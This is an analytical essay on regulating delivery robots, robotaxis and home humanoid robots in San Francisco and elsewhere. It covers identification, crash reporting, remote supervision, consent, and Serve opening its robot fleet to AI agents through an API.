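A requirement to carry identification is the easiest rule to copy. Cars have license plates, and San Francisco requires contact details on delivery robots during tests, but other machines on the same sidewalk may have neither. In November 2026 a journalist filmed a robot dog walking a real dog through the city's Mission Bay neighborhood, and it was unclear whether the machine was steering itself or somebody was controlling it remotely (Newsroom America, *Tesla Opens Cybercab to Private Buyers as Robotics Startups Face Setbacks*, 2026). The city's delivery robot law probably does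 not apply, because the robot dog was not moving goods. If the law had covered any unattended machine on a sidewalk, a passer-by with a complaint would at least have known whom to contact.

Delivery robot companies have more to learn about incident reporting from robotaxi companies than the reverse. Federal regulators began requiring reports of driverless car crashes in 2021, and Waymo publishes its mileage. Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, Fortune reported. The analysis is the company's own, but it accounts for miles driven and includes a human baseline, and outsiders can check part of it against the crash reports. No operating company has published anything similar for delivery robots. Choosing a human baseline for them would take some thought, since the same delivery might otherwise be made by a courier on foot,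 on a bicycle or in a car.

Remote human backup carries over less well to driverless cars, because it depends on what happens while the machine waits for help. A robot that stops on a sidewalk is usually safe, except in places such as curb ramps and railroad tracks. But in the five seconds an operator might need to understand a scene, a car at 65 miles an hour covers about 480 feet, and stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous too. So a driverless car has to handle emergencies by itself and use remote staff mainly for advice.

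Home-cleaning humanoid robots have launched in San Francisco with a person steering each one remotely. Coco began in much the same way. This arrangement makes responsibility clearer than when one operator watches ten machines, because the operator directly controls the robot. The staffing questions would return if companies assigned each operator several homes. Stopping may also be less safe for a humanoid than for a sidewalk robot, since a humanoid that cuts its power could fall over or drop a pan of hot water.

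Consent is easier to get in a home. The householder invites the humanoid in, can learn that a person will be looking through its cameras, and can send it away. Guests and children have less say, but they are few and the householder can warn them. Robotaxis are more like delivery robots, because pedestrians and other drivers have not agreed to share the road with them. The 2021 pilots don't solve the problem for either machine. Urbanism Next found that events and demonstrations were the best way to engage residents, but meeting a robot at a farmers' market doesn't mean that someone agrees to meet one every day.

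### When software places the order

In November 2026 Serve opened its fleet to outside developers. Its new portal has a public API, which lets other companies' programs order deliveries, and a practice version with simulated robots, according to Newsroom America's summary of the newsletter The Rundown Robotics. Developers, small merchants and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf) can now order robots without going through Uber Eats or DoorDash. The Robot Report said third parties can use the service to build new delivery services on more than 2,000 robots. One aim is to spare small businesses the apps' high commissions, according to DonanımHaber's *Teslimat uygulamalarının komisyonlarına robotlu çözüm*.

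The AI agent chooses the errand, while Serve still handles dispatch, routing, navigation and remote supervision. If the robot knocks somebody over, the injured person's claim against Serve is much the same whoever ordered the trip. But there may no longer be a large delivery app to sue as well.

Who gave the instruction matters more when the errand itself causes the trouble. Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to keep a stall supplied, and a fault makes it order the same box of cups 40 times on a Saturday afternoon. Forty robots could then arrive on one block, each driving correctly. The owner never asked for 40 deliveries, the agent's developer never chose the street, and Serve only accepted valid orders. Current laws are poorly suited to this case. Virginia and Pennsylvania do not treat the shop owner, who is a customer, as a robot's operator, and the dispatcher exemption in Virginia's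 original law might well have covered the developer.

Serve is in the best position to prevent this, because it sees all the orders and knows where its robots are. It could limit how many robots one account can send to a block and refuse orders when a sidewalk is busy. Each order should also be traceable to a person or company that has accepted responsibility for it, much as a phone number is traceable to a subscriber. Delivery apps already do some of this by registering their merchants and customers. It is unclear what checks Serve makes on the people behind an AI agent, or how many agents have placed orders so far.

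People place orders one at a time, usually when they are hungry, which limits how many robots are out. Software can order all day, and Serve has plenty of idle robots to send. A city that planned for lunchtime deliveries might end up with robots carrying stock between shops all afternoon. A cap on the number of robots would still work, but a rule based on the number of restaurants or customers in an area would not.

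### Are the stakes too low to teach much?

There is a good case against drawing wider lessons from delivery robots. A two-ton car at 65 miles an hour carries more than 10,000 times the energy of a Starship robot at walking pace, so companies can learn by making mistakes on the sidewalk. Robots from Serve and Coco each broke a bus shelter, and the companies then changed their practices, but nobody would accept that method for freeway driving. The fleets have also been small. Three robots in Pittsburgh could not show what happens when 50 share a shopping street, let alone when a city depends on a machine for its ambulances.

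The money involved is small too. Long Beach told Serve that the company had no suitable license, and Serve stopped its deliveries. A firm with billions of dollars at stake might have gone to court or to the state legislature. When a sidewalk robot does harm, somebody can usually see it, film it and move the machine, whereas software that wrongly rejects job applications may do more damage before anyone notices a pattern.

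These differences weaken some lessons more than others. A rule that worked for delivery robots may fail for faster machines or richer companies, so its success on the sidewalk is weak evidence that it would work elsewhere. Failure looks more informative at first, because a city that can't get a trip count from a delivery robot company would seem unlikely to get better data from a more powerful one.

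But that inference is also shaky, because when the stakes are low, few people bother to collect data. Robotaxis can kill, so federal regulators demanded crash reports, and California's regulator acted on the freeway incidents even though Waymo said they had caused no collisions or injuries. Cities might have collected much better data on delivery robots if the robots were more dangerous.

Home humanoids, like delivery robots, are few and slow, so regulators may not feel much urgency about them. But most of what the public knows about delivery robots came from bystanders, who won't be there to film an accident in someone's kitchen or report it to 311. A city that wanted to know how the humanoids were performing would have to rely on the householder or the company.
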